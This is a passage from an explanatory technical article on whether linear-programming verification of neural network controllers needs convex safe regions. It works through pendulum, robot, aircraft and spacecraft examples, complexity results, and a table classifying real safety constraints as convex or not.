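# Convex and non-convex safety specifications in linear-programming verification of neural controllers

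## Safe regions, linear programs and neural controllers

A safety specification for a control system is a region of states that the system must never leave, called the safe region. All other states make up the unsafe region. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as positions, angles and speeds. Test runs can suggest that a controller respects the specification, but a proof usually comes from a computer program. Many such programs use linear programming, a well-understood kind of optimisation, and tend to accept only convex safe regions (roughly, those without dents, holes or gaps). It is less clear how far the mathematics requires this restriction and what engineers lose by accepting it.

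Neural networks have made such proofs more desirable and harder to get. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a network as a controller, adjusts the network by trial and error until it receives a high reward in simulation. The trained network often controls better than conventional software, but nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave.

### A pendulum in a closed loop

The standard small example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that pivots at its base and falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Its state is a pair of numbers: the angle η from the vertical, in degrees, and the angular velocity ω, in degrees per second. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, first required only that both numbers stay below 90. They then tightened the limit to 30 to model a Segway, the two-wheeled personal transporter,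 which must not swing far. The tighter version reads:

- starting states: |η| ≤ 20° and |ω| ≤ 20°/s
- safe region: |η| < 30° and |ω| < 30°/s

In the plane of η and ω, the starting states fill a square and the safe region is a larger square around it. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) still uses the example, comparing methods on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole.

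A controller is a rule that turns the current state into a command, here a movement of the wheels. The controller and the physics together form the closed loop, which determines the next state from the current one. Digital controllers act at fixed intervals, so a common way to approximate the next state is Euler's method, which adds to each number in the state its current rate of change multiplied by the time step. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a pendulum at 10° moving back toward 0° at 5°/s will be at 9.95° one step later. Its new velocity depends on gravity and the command.

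Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls a closed loop that contains a neural network a neural feedback loop. The feedback makes the loop hard to analyse because each output of the network changes the network's next input, so any slack in an estimate of the outputs grows from step to step.

Many of these controllers are ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces, so *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) treats "piecewise linear" and "ReLU neural network" as two descriptions of the same closed loop.

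### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Zhu and colleagues ran their trained network on the 30-degree pendulum 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps each. It entered the unsafe region in 41 runs, a failure rate of about 4 per cent, which is easy to detect by testing. Other controllers fail less often. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, recorded 7 violations in 1,000 runs for a network that steers a platoon of four cars. At that rate, an engineer who stops after 100 runs has about an even chance of seeing no violation. Even after 1,000 runs without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 3 in 1,000. More runs would lower this bound, but testing cannot cover all of the infinitely many states in the starting square.

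The deeper difficulty is that every test ends, while the specification must hold at every future step. At 0.01 seconds per step, 5,000 steps cover 50 seconds. If a faulty closed loop increases the angle by 0.005 per cent at every step, an angle of 20° reaches 25.7° after 5,000 steps, so the run counts as safe, but the angle passes 30° at step 8,110. A test of 10,000 steps would catch this fault but miss a slower one.

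A proof gets round this with an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If some closed loop halves both the angle and the velocity at every step, then the starting square is invariant, because half of a number no larger than 20 is no larger than 20. To prove safety, Zhu and colleagues look for a set that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
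2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. The closed loop sends every state in the set to a state in the set.

If a check of all states in the set at once shows that none can leave it in a single step, then by induction a system that starts in the set stays there forever. This check replaces an endless series of simulations. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses the same argument for continuous-time systems.

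The safe region is seldom invariant itself. For example, a pendulum at 29.9° moving outward at 29°/s is within both limits, but one step later its angle is 29.9 + 0.29 = 30.19°, which exceeds the angle limit. No command could have prevented this, because the velocity had already fixed the next angle. The prover therefore has to find a smaller invariant set that lies inside the safe region and contains the starting states. For the 90-degree pendulum, the invariant set that Zhu and colleagues found was much smaller than the region the specification allowed. The largest possible invariant set within the safe region is the maximal admissible set, which consists of all states from which the closed loop stays in the safe region forever.

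Such a proof covers only the engineer's model of the closed loop. Shi and colleagues replace the real dynamics with a linear approximation, and they acknowledge that their method may not carry over to systems that such an approximation fits badly. In both works, the proof also covers a simple substitute for the network, and the network may do things the substitute never would. Both close this second gap with a runtime shield, a small program that replaces the network's command with the substitute's when the command fails a check. On the 30-degree pendulum, the shield of Zhu and colleagues removed all 41 violations and overrode only 414 of five million decisions.

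### "And", "or" and "except"

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* writes this condition as follows: if x₁ and x₂ belong to the set, so does θx₁ + (1 − θ)x₂ for every θ between 0 and 1. The pendulum's safe square is convex, as is a disc. A ring is not convex, because a segment between opposite sides crosses the empty middle.

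A specification that requires several linear bounds to hold at once defines a convex region. For example, the bound η ≤ 30 limits an angle to 30°. If the angle is 12° in one state and 28° in another, it is between 12° and 28° in every state on the segment joining them, so the whole segment satisfies the bound. The same is true for a bound on any linear function of the state, because the function's value along a segment always lies between its values at the two ends. If two states satisfy any number of such bounds, so does every state on the segment between them.

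A bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities that must all hold is a polytope. The pendulum's square needs four: η ≤ 30, −η ≤ 30, ω ≤ 30 and −ω ≤ 30. The specification uses "<" instead of "≤", but the two differ only on the edge of the square. A disc is convex but is not a polytope, because its boundary can't be made from finitely many straight edges.

Joining convex constraints with "or", unlike "and", can produce a non-convex safe region. Suppose the pendulum carries a sensor that fails within 5° of the vertical, so the specification requires η ≤ −5 or η ≥ 5. The states with angles −10° and 10° and zero velocity are both allowed, but their midpoint, the upright rod at rest, is forbidden. The safe region is therefore not convex, even though each of its two pieces is. Specifications joined by "or" are called disjunctive specifications.

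A requirement to stay out of a region is typically a set of conditions joined by "or". Suppose a robot moves on a floor with a square pillar that occupies the points where |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. The robot avoids the pillar if x < −1 or x > 1 or y < −1 or y > 1. The positions (−2, 0) and (2, 0) are both safe, but the segment between them runs through the pillar, so the safe region is not convex. It is a single connected piece with a hole in it. The pendulum's unsafe region is also defined by conditions joined by "or", since a state is unsafe if its angle or velocity is too large in either direction. The pendulum's safe region is convex, and convex safe regions routinely occur together with non-convex unsafe regions.

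A safe region specified with an "or" or a ban can still be convex. For example, "η ≤ 20 or η ≤ 30" is equivalent to η ≤ 30, and a ban on angles above 25° removes a strip from the edge of the pendulum's square, leaving a rectangle. The region is non-convex when forbidden states lie between allowed ones.

### What a linear program is

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities that must all hold. For the pendulum, the step rule above gives the next angle as η + 0.01ω. A linear program can find the largest next angle from any state in the safe square, edge included, by maximising η + 0.01ω subject to the square's four inequalities. The maximum is 30.3, at the corner where η = 30 and ω = 30. The pendulum can therefore break the angle limit within one step, which confirms that the square is not invariant. Over the smaller starting square, the maximum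 is 20.2, so no starting state can break the angle limit in its first step.

A linear program with two variables can be solved by hand. With many variables and hundreds of inequalities, a solver still finds the exact maximum in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is partly because linear programs belong to the larger class of convex optimisation problems. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that any local optimum of a convex problem is also a global optimum. Without convexity, one has to choose between local methods, which may stop at a point that is not the global optimum, and global methods, which may take exponentially long.

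A local search that stops at the wrong point invalidates a safety proof. If it finds a maximum next angle of 29° when another corner of the region leads to 31°, the engineer will certify an unsafe controller.

### Three claims about convexity

The question of how much convexity matters comes from a short passage on limitations in the 2025 version of the paper by Shi and colleagues. Their tool, Aegis, builds runtime shields around a linear controller that it proves safe with linear programs. They write that Aegis "assumes that safety specifications define convex regions". They attribute this assumption to the linear programs, which in their view cannot verify disjunctive specifications, whose regions may have holes or separate parts.

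Shi and colleagues also claim that other methods assume convex safe regions. Their example is the earlier tool of Zhu and colleagues, which proves safety with a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Shi and colleagues say the safe regions of these certificates must be convex, or the optimisation would become intractable. They argue that the restriction does little harm because many real limits, such as bounds on velocity, acceleration or joint angles, are convex.

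The passage gives reasons for these claims but no measurements. The experiments do not help either, since all eight test systems have specifications that consist of simple bounds joined by "and". The following sections test the three claims separately, because one can be false while the others are true. What linear programs can verify and what a barrier certificate requires are both mathematical questions, though the mathematics is different. Whether real limits are mostly convex depends on the machines and their surroundings. For example, a joint's range of angles is convex, but the free space on a warehouse floor with pillars is not.

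The word "convex" causes much of the difficulty because it has three senses in this literature. A safe region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its states. A set of certificates is convex if a weighted average of any two functions that prove safety also proves safety, which is how Zhu and colleagues explain the word in a footnote. An optimisation problem is convex if it minimises a convex function over a convex set of candidates, which may be states of the system or coefficients of a certificate. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points.

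A convex safe region does not guarantee a convex optimisation problem. Suppose a ReLU network controls the pendulum, and we want to find the largest angular velocity that can follow from any state in the safe square. The square is still convex, but, as Everett notes, the network's units generally make the optimisation problem non-convex. Finding the exact answer then calls for a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

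## What a linear program can check about a region

If the model and the controller are both linear, the next state of the pendulum is Mx, where x is the current state and M is a fixed matrix. A safety proof then needs no 0/1 variables. Each of the three conditions on the invariant set requires one set to lie inside another, so any tool that tests inclusion can check all three.

### One linear program per inequality

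Let the candidate invariant set X and the safe region S be polytopes. X is the set of states with Ax ≤ b, and S is the set of states with Hx ≤ h, where each matrix row gives one linear inequality. X lies inside S if every state in X satisfies every inequality of S. To check inequality i, a linear program maximises Hᵢx over X. The inequality holds throughout X if the maximum is at most hᵢ. Mangasarian proves in *Set Containment Characterization* that one such program per inequality of S is enough to decide whether X lies inside S, so the test takes polynomial time. When the test fails, the solver returns a state in X that violates the specification.

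For example, let X be the pendulum's starting square, |η| ≤ 20 and |ω| ≤ 20. Let S be the larger square, |η| ≤ 30 and |ω| ≤ 30, with one corner cut off by the requirement η + ω ≤ 35. This requirement excludes states in which the rod leans far to one side while falling fast in that direction. S has five inequalities, so the test takes five linear programs. Four of them have a maximum of 20, which is below 30. The fifth has a maximum of η + ω = 40 at the corner (20, 20), which is above 35, so X is not inside S.

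Adding the inequality η + 2ω ≤ 45 shrinks X and lowers the largest value of η + ω to 32.5, at η = 20 and ω = 12.5. The smaller X passes the test.

### A proof made of weights

Anyone can confirm the figure of 32.5 without a solver. Take half of the inequality η ≤ 20 and half of η + 2ω ≤ 45, and add them:

½η + ½(η + 2ω) = η + ω ≤ 10 + 22.5 = 32.5

Every state in X satisfies both original inequalities, so it also satisfies their weighted sum. The weights must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

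The same idea works for all the inequalities of S at once. Collect the weights in a matrix Λ (capital lambda), with one row for each inequality of S and one column for each inequality of X. Then X lies inside S exactly when some Λ without negative entries satisfies

ΛA = H and Λb ≤ h.

In the example, Λ has five rows and five columns. Each of the first four rows has a single 1, because η ≤ 30 follows from η ≤ 20 alone, and similarly for the other three limits. The last row is (½, 0, 0, 0, ½).

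If x is in X, then Hx = ΛAx ≤ Λb ≤ h, which proves one direction. The other direction follows from Farkas' lemma: if a linear inequality holds at every point of a non-empty polytope, some weighted sum of the polytope's own inequalities is at least as strong. The condition that X is non-empty matters little in practice, since one more linear program can check it.

*Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) compares the two versions of the test. Solving one small program per inequality is often faster than solving a single large program for all the weights, but the weights are useful when part of X is still undecided. An engineer can treat the position of X, or a linear map that stretches it, as an unknown and add the conditions on Λ to a larger design problem, which remains linear.

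The weights can also prove invariance. The next state Mx stays in X if AMx ≤ b for every x in X, so the conditions become ΛA = AM and Λb ≤ b. For the closed loop that halves the angle and the velocity, the earlier proof of invariance takes this form when Λ has ½ along its diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

### Obstacles are cheap

S has been convex so far, and a state is unsafe if it violates at least one of S's inequalities. The unsafe region is therefore a union of half-spaces Hᵢx > hᵢ, and each linear program checks whether X intersects one of them. This test works because X and each half-space are convex, not because S is, so it works equally well for forbidden sets with other convex shapes.

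Suppose an obstacle is the polytope Gx ≤ g. X avoids the obstacle exactly when no state satisfies both Ax ≤ b and Gx ≤ g. A linear-programming solver can check whether such a state exists with one feasibility test. If the unsafe region is a union of m such obstacles, the solver can check whether X is safe with m tests, even though the safe region may have m holes.

The robot's floor has a square pillar at |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, where x and y are now floor coordinates. Let X be the triangle with x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 4. Every point of the pillar has x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, so x + y ≤ 2 there. This contradicts x + y ≥ 3, so the triangle misses the pillar. This proof also adds inequalities, but here they lead to a contradiction.

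The pendulum with the faulty sensor is just as easy to check. Its specification, η ≤ −5 or η ≥ 5, forbids a single convex strip, −5 < η < 5. The edges of the strip are allowed, so a set X that only touches them should pass. The program can check this by finding the largest t for which some state in X satisfies −5 + t ≤ η ≤ 5 − t. X enters the strip exactly when this t is positive.

One linear program checks this disjunctive specification, so Shi and colleagues are wrong to say that linear programs cannot verify disjunctive specifications, at least when a tool already has a convex set X to check. If their tool does need a convex safe region, that must be because of how it constructs X.

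Obstacles can also have curved boundaries. Mangasarian extends the test to this case, where each linear program becomes a convex program. For a round pillar of radius 2 at the origin, the program minimises x² + y² over the triangle. The minimum is 4.5, at (1.5, 1.5), which is greater than the squared radius of 4, so the triangle misses this pillar too. Mangasarian developed these results for classifiers that incorporate expert knowledge, and remarks that the tests stay tractable even though the outer set is not convex.

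### Free regions are expensive

An engineer could instead describe the safe region as a union of obstacle-free polytopes. They must then check whether the union covers X, which is much harder, even when X is a cube and each polytope is a box.

The problem is coNP-hard. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP.

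The proof starts from logical formulas in "or of ands" form, such as

(x₁) or (not x₁ and x₂) or (not x₂).

Deciding whether such a formula is true for every choice of true and false is a standard coNP-complete problem, meaning that it is coNP-hard and also belongs to coNP. Let X be the unit cube, where each coordinate xᵢ runs from 0 to 1. Turn each bracketed term into a box inside the cube by requiring xᵢ ≥ ½ if the term contains xᵢ, and xᵢ ≤ ½ if it contains "not xᵢ". The boxes cover the cube exactly when the formula is always true:

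- Suppose the boxes cover the cube. Each choice of true and false corresponds to a corner of the cube, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Some box contains that corner, and the term behind this box is true for that choice. The formula is therefore always true.
- Suppose the formula is always true. Take any point in the cube and round each coordinate to 1 if it is at least ½, and to 0 otherwise. Some term is true at the rounded point. If the term contains xᵢ, the original coordinate was at least ½, and if it contains "not xᵢ", the coordinate was below ½. The original point therefore lies in the term's box.

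In the example, the three boxes are the right half of a square, its upper left quarter and its lower half. Together they cover the square. Without the last term, the lower left quarter is uncovered, so the formula is false when x₁ and x₂ are both false.

A fast test for coverage would therefore also be a fast test for formulas, and most researchers believe no such test exists. With a list of obstacles, a program can show that X is unsafe by finding a state of X inside one obstacle, so it can check the obstacles separately. An uncovered state, however, must lie outside every free region at once, and it may violate a different inequality for each. With N free regions of k inequalities each, there are kᴺ combinations to consider.

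X is safe if it fits inside one of the free regions, but it can also be safe when only their union contains it. Sadraddini and Tedrake encode the single-region condition with 0/1 variables for problems in which X is still undecided. For a fixed X, checking it takes only one ordinary inclusion test per region. The space around the square pillar is the union of four half-planes, one beyond each side. The triangle from the earlier example is safe, but a tool that requires a single free region would reject it, because its corners include (−1, 4) and (4, −1) and no single half-plane contains both.

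The hardness result concerns specifications that involve many coordinates. Ten square pillars on a floor have 40 sides, and 40 lines divide a plane into at most 821 regions. A program can check which of these regions X enters and test whether each of those lies in a free region. The limit of 821 still holds if the state also includes velocities, because the pillars restrict only the robot's position.

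### Hard cases with convex regions

Suppose the safe region is a ball, so that the state must stay within a fixed distance of some target. Freund and Orlin (1985), in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems*, prove that deciding whether a polytope given by inequalities lies inside a ball is coNP-complete. If the ball is an obstacle instead, the safe region is non-convex, but Mangasarian's convex program can check in polynomial time whether the polytope avoids the ball.

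Checking that X stays out of a ball means finding the point of X nearest the ball's centre, while checking that X stays inside means finding the farthest point. Finding the nearest point is a convex problem. The farthest point is always a corner, and *Containment problems for polytopes and spectrahedra* (Kellner, Theobald and Trabandt, 2012) shows how a cube's corners can encode a logical formula. The proof makes the ball slightly too small to contain the corners and adds inequalities that cut off the corners where the formula is false. The remaining polytope extends outside the ball exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true.

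The difficulty of checking that X lies inside S also depends on how the two polytopes are described. A polytope can be given as a list of inequalities or a list of corners, and a box in n dimensions has 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ corners. If X is given by its corners and S by its inequalities, it is enough to substitute each corner into each inequality. If the descriptions are swapped, the problem is coNP-complete, as Freund and Orlin show, even though both sets are still convex polytopes.

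Villanueva and Houska (2026), in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete*, consider a linear system with no fixed controller and ask whether every state in a polytope X has some permitted command that keeps the next state in X. A set of linear programs can answer this when X is described by its corners, but the problem is coNP-complete when X is described by inequalities.

Their proof builds a system that keeps its state in X only if the current state is a weighted average of given points. If X contains a cube of such states, the commands succeed everywhere exactly when the cube lies inside the polytope with those points as corners. Checking this containment is one of Freund and Orlin's hard problems. A fixed linear controller avoids the difficulty because the next state is Mx, so the ordinary inclusion test applies.

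### When the starting set is non-convex

The obstacle test allows a non-convex safe region but needs a convex X. All the inequalities in a linear program must hold together, so a single program cannot search a ring or a pair of separate boxes. An engineer has to cut such a set into convex pieces and test each one. With N pieces and m obstacles, this takes N × m feasibility tests, which is manageable for a single step.

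The pieces can multiply over many steps. In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) follow all possible states of a system forward in time, starting from a union of polytopes. Each unit of a ReLU layer is either on or off, so a layer with n units can split one polytope into as many as 2ⁿ pieces, and the next step can split each piece again.

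The example from Xiang and colleagues has two state variables and a network with four ReLU units. Four lines divide a plane into at most 11 regions, so each piece becomes at most 11 pieces per step. This allows up to about 26 billion pieces after ten steps. Many of them may be empty, but Xiang and colleagues report that the number grows rapidly and makes long runs intractable.

To keep the number of pieces from growing, the method replaces all the pieces of the reachable set at each step with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. This leaves a single polytope per step but adds states that the system can never reach. In the example, the unsafe region is a box, so the safe region has a hole. The method proves safety for the first five steps. Over ten steps, the enlarged set overlaps the unsafe box and the result is inconclusive, although none of 400 simulated trajectories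 enters the box. The proof fails because the reachable set is no longer convex and its convex hull is too large. The hole in the safe region does not cause the failure, since checking a convex set against a box is easy.

The same growth can occur with a linear controller if a method starts from the safe region and works backwards. Suppose an engineer divides the floor around a pillar into four rectangles. A robot that is safe now and for the next ten steps is in one of these rectangles at each of 11 moments, which gives 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) possible sequences. Describing the unsafe states instead avoids this growth. For a linear closed loop, the states that hit the pillar after exactly j steps form one convex set, so looking ten steps further adds only ten convex sets.

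### How the cost grows with a neural network

A ReLU network splits the states into pieces, so checking a single step takes longer as the network grows. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) consider whether a network sends every point of an input polytope P into a polytope Q of permitted outputs. They prove that, for two kinds of network, the time needed to check this is polynomial in the number of neurons when everything else is held fixed.

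One kind of network is the shallow network, with a single layer of ReLU units. The other, the two-level-lattice network, computes several affine functions, takes the smallest value within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. Any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces can be written in this form.

Their method divides the input space into regions on which the network is affine, and solves one linear program per region for each inequality of Q. A shallow network with N units has 2ᴺ on/off patterns, but most of them never occur when the network has few inputs. N flat boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into at most

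C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k boundaries out of N. For fixed d, this number grows roughly like Nᵈ. The method also finds the regions that exist without going through all 2ᴺ patterns.

"Everything else" includes the number of inputs d, the number of outputs and the two polytopes. The number of inputs matters most because it appears in the exponent. For shallow networks, the bound is proportional to Nᵈ⁺² times the time needed to solve one linear program. A network with 64 units has at most 2,081 regions if it controls the pendulum, which has two state variables. With 12 state variables, as in a common model of a drone, the maximum is about 4 trillion. Ferlez and Shoukry state that their algorithms are exponential in the input dimension.

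A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this dependence. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, even for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logical formulas take exponential time to solve. For deeper networks, their algorithm takes time proportional to n^(dL) times a polynomial in the size of the input, where n is the number of units per layer and L is the number of hidden layers. They also show that depth makes the problem hard even when the number of inputs is fixed.

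Ferlez and Shoukry avoid the problem of depth by considering only lattice networks. They acknowledge that some deep networks have exponentially many affine pieces, so an equivalent lattice network needs exponentially many neurons. A bound that is polynomial in the size of the lattice network may then be exponential in the size of the original deep network.

For a linear system with such a controller, the same method can check whether a polytope is invariant. The check covers only one time step, so pieces do not accumulate over time as they do in Xiang and colleagues' method. The argument also holds when Q is not convex. The network is affine on each region, so if the forbidden outputs consist of m convex obstacles, m feasibility tests per region are enough, and the running time remains polynomial in the number of neurons.

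## Which real safety constraints are convex

Checking a given set against an obstacle takes little computation whether or not the safe region is convex. But many tools require a convex region, so it matters how many real limits define one. Shi and colleagues argue that bounds on velocity, acceleration and joint angles are "naturally convex". This is true of any limit that keeps a single state variable within an interval. Other limits on the same quantities do not take this form: an aircraft must not fly too slowly, a docking spacecraft must slow down as it approaches, and a robot arm must keep its tip below a ceiling.

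Two tests are enough to classify most constraints. A safe region is convex if it is the set of states where g(x) ≤ 0 for some convex function g, because g on a line segment never exceeds the larger of its values at the endpoints. Finding two safe states whose midpoint is unsafe proves that a region is not convex. In the table, ‖v‖ is the speed, which is the length of the velocity vector v.

| Constraint | Safe states | Verdict | Reason |
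|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for a speed, joint angle or cart position | l ≤ x ≤ u | Convex, linear | Two linear inequalities |
| Following gap | d ≥ d₀ + T·v | Convex, linear | One linear inequality in d and v |
| Top speed in any direction | ‖v‖ ≤ v_max | Convex, curved | ‖(v + w)/2‖ ≤ (‖v‖ + ‖w‖)/2 |
| Braking before a fixed obstacle | d ≥ v²/(2a) | Convex, curved | ((v + w)/2)² ≤ (v² + w²)/2 |
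| Braking behind a car that moves at speed w | d ≥ (v² − w²)/(2a) | Non-convex | For v = 30 and a = 6, w = 30 with d = 5 and w = 0 with d = 80 are safe, but w = 15 with d = 42.5 is not |
| Minimum speed | ‖v‖ ≥ v_min | Non-convex | v and −v average to 0 |
| Speed limit that grows with distance from a target | ‖v‖ ≤ ν₀ + ν₁‖p‖ | Non-convex | Positions p and −p average to the target, where the limit is only ν₀ |
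| Stall boundary | n ≤ (V/V_s)² | Non-convex | V = V_s with n = 1 and V = 1.5V_s with n = 2.25 average to n = 1.625, above the limit of 1.5625 |
| Minimum engine thrust | ‖T‖ ≥ 800 N | Non-convex | 800 N tilted 30° left and 800 N tilted 30° right average to 693 N |
| Separation of two vehicles | ‖p₁ − p₂‖ ≥ r | Non-convex | If the vehicles swap places, the average puts both at one point |
| Vertical separation of aircraft | h ≥ 100 or h ≤ −100 | Non-convex, two parts | 150 and −150 average to 0 |
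| Height of an arm's tip | sin q ≤ 0.5, for q from 0° to 180° | Non-convex, two parts | 20° and 160° average to 90° |

### Straight and curved convex limits

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition between tools that verify neural controllers. One of its benchmarks requires a car with adaptive cruise control to stay at least 10 + 1.4v metres behind the car in front, where v is its own speed in metres per second. At 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 52 m. The required distance is linear in v, so a single linear inequality describes the safe region.

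A top speed that applies in every direction gives a disc of velocities. A linear-programming tool needs a polygon inside the disc. A regular polygon with k corners on the circle covers this fraction of the disc's area:

(k/2π) · sin(2π/k)

The largest square inside a disc covers 63.7 per cent of its area, a regular octagon 90.0 per cent and a regular 16-gon 97.4 per cent. Doubling the number of sides cuts the uncovered area to roughly a quarter, and each side adds one linear program to the inclusion test. The loss is greater in three dimensions, where the largest cube inside a ball fills only 36.8 per cent of its volume.

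Some safety specifications are already boxes. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) includes a separate limit on the spacecraft's speed along each axis, set to the speed that the thrusters can cancel within a fixed time. A polytope represents this limit exactly.

Braking distance also gives a curved region. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 75 m to stop. The safe states lie above the parabola d = v²/(2a), which an engineer can replace with straight lines joining points on it. A single line from 0 to 30 m/s gives the rule d ≥ 2.5v. This rule is safe, but at 15 m/s it requires 37.5 m, twice the true braking distance. With three lines, each covering 10 m/s, the required distance exceeds the true one by at most 2.1 m.

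The braking rule is convex only because the obstacle stands still. If the car in front is also moving and can brake just as hard, its braking distance adds to the available room. The formula subtracts this distance, which curves the boundary the other way, so the rule is no longer convex.

A second dimension can also destroy convexity. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) keeps an inspecting spacecraft within 800 m of its target. The limit ‖p‖ ≤ 800 describes a ball, which is convex. A spacecraft near the edge may be moving outward too fast to stop, however, so the paper uses a braking rule instead:

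outward speed ≤ √(2a(800 − ‖p‖))

On a straight line this is the convex rule from the table, with d as the distance left to the edge, but in a plane it is not convex. For example, one spacecraft could be 200 m east of the target, moving north, and another 200 m north of the target, moving east at the same speed. Neither has any outward speed, so both satisfy the rule at any speed. The average of their states is north-east of the target and moving directly away from it at 71 per cent of their speed, which breaks the rule if they are fast enough.

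### Minimum speeds, stall and separation

For a car that only drives forwards, a minimum speed is one linear inequality. An aircraft can fly in any direction, so the same requirement excludes a disc centred on zero from its velocity plane, and the remaining set is not convex.

Most aircraft also have a minimum speed that depends on how hard they turn. The load factor n is the lift divided by the weight, which is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60°. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the speed and equals the aircraft's weight at the stalling speed V_s, so the load factor at speed V is at most (V/V_s)².

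US certification rules for large aeroplanes contain the same curve, solved for speed. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a design manoeuvring speed of at least V_S1·√n, where V_S1 is the stalling speed with the flaps retracted and n is the limit load factor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets n by weight; it must be at least 2.5 and need not exceed 3.8. If n is 2.5, the flight envelope has a flat top at that load factor, which the stall curve meets at 1.58 times the stalling speed. The flat top is a linear constraint, but the stall curve to its left makes the envelope non-convex.

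Many rocket engines cannot run at very low thrust. The lunar lander in *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent* (2026) has a dead zone below 600 N, and its guidance keeps the thrust at 800 N or more. *Powered Descent Guidance via First-Order Optimization with Expansive Projection* (2023) names two non-convex constraints on landing, a minimum thrust and a limit on the thrust angle. The angle constraint is non-convex only when the limit is above 90°, since a smaller limit or one of exactly 90° gives a convex cone.

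Work on spacecraft docking, where a "deputy" approaches a "chief", commonly uses a speed limit that grows with the distance between them. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* applies one alongside its limits for each axis, to make the deputy slow down on approach. In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), the limit is 0.2 m/s at the docking radius of 10 m and rises by 2n for each metre beyond that, where n is the chief's orbital rate. The paper relates these values to the elliptical paths that a spacecraft follows without thrust. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) tests its proof method on a docking task with a distance-dependent speed limit.

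How far this region departs from convexity depends on where the deputy can be. Sasaki and colleagues use the limit 0.2 + 2n‖p‖ with n = 0.001027, which gives 0.41 m/s at a distance of 100 m. The deputy may therefore travel at 0.4 m/s when it is 100 m west or 100 m east of the chief, but the limit is only 0.2 m/s at the midpoint of those positions, where the chief is. In the benchmark, the deputy starts with both coordinates between 70 and 106 m. The limit is 0.461 m/s at (70, 106) and (106, 70), and 0.456 m/s at their midpoint. Within this starting area, the departure from convexity is only about 1 per cent of the speed limit.

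The cruise-control gap constraint is linear because one car is always in front. If either vehicle may pass the other, the rule becomes ‖p₁ − p₂‖ ≥ r, and the safe region is non-convex because it has a hole. The competition's aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, checks only the altitude difference, although a near mid-air collision means less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. Its safe region therefore has two separate parts, one for passing above the other aircraft and one for passing below.

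In six of the table's eight non-convex rows, the unsafe region is itself convex. These regions are a disc of slow velocities, a ball of weak thrusts, the area above the stall curve, the set of positions in which two vehicles are too close, a strip of altitudes and a range of joint angles. The obstacle test handles each with one linear or convex program. A maximum speed is a convex constraint but is harder to check, because the candidate set has to lie inside a ball. In the remaining two non-convex rows, the docking limit and braking behind a moving car, neither the safe nor the unsafe region is convex.

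### The same limit in other coordinates

A joint-angle interval is convex, as Shi and colleagues state, but a limit on height can allow a non-convex set of joint angles. For example, a single-link arm might have a joint angle q that runs from 0° to 180° and a ceiling above it at half the arm's length, so the tip must satisfy sin q ≤ 0.5. This is one linear inequality in the tip's height, but in the joint angle it permits only q ≤ 30° or q ≥ 150°, which is not a convex region. If the motor stops at 90°, only the interval from 0° to 30° remains, and the region is convex again.

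A change of coordinates can make some limits linear, but the new coordinates must also describe the motion. The stall boundary is linear in V² and n, and the docking limit is linear in distance and speed. However, the docking benchmark's equations of motion are linear in the deputy's position and velocity. Distance and speed alone do not determine the next state, because they omit the direction of travel.

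Rocket landing shows the opposite trade. The acceleration due to thrust is T/m, which is not linear because the mass m falls as fuel burns. *Powered Descent Guidance via First-Order Optimization with Expansive Projection* therefore replaces thrust with thrust per unit mass, and mass with its logarithm z. This makes the equations of motion linear, but the plain interval for the size of the thrust, from ρ₁ to ρ₂, turns into

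ρ₁e^(−z) ≤ σ ≤ ρ₂e^(−z),

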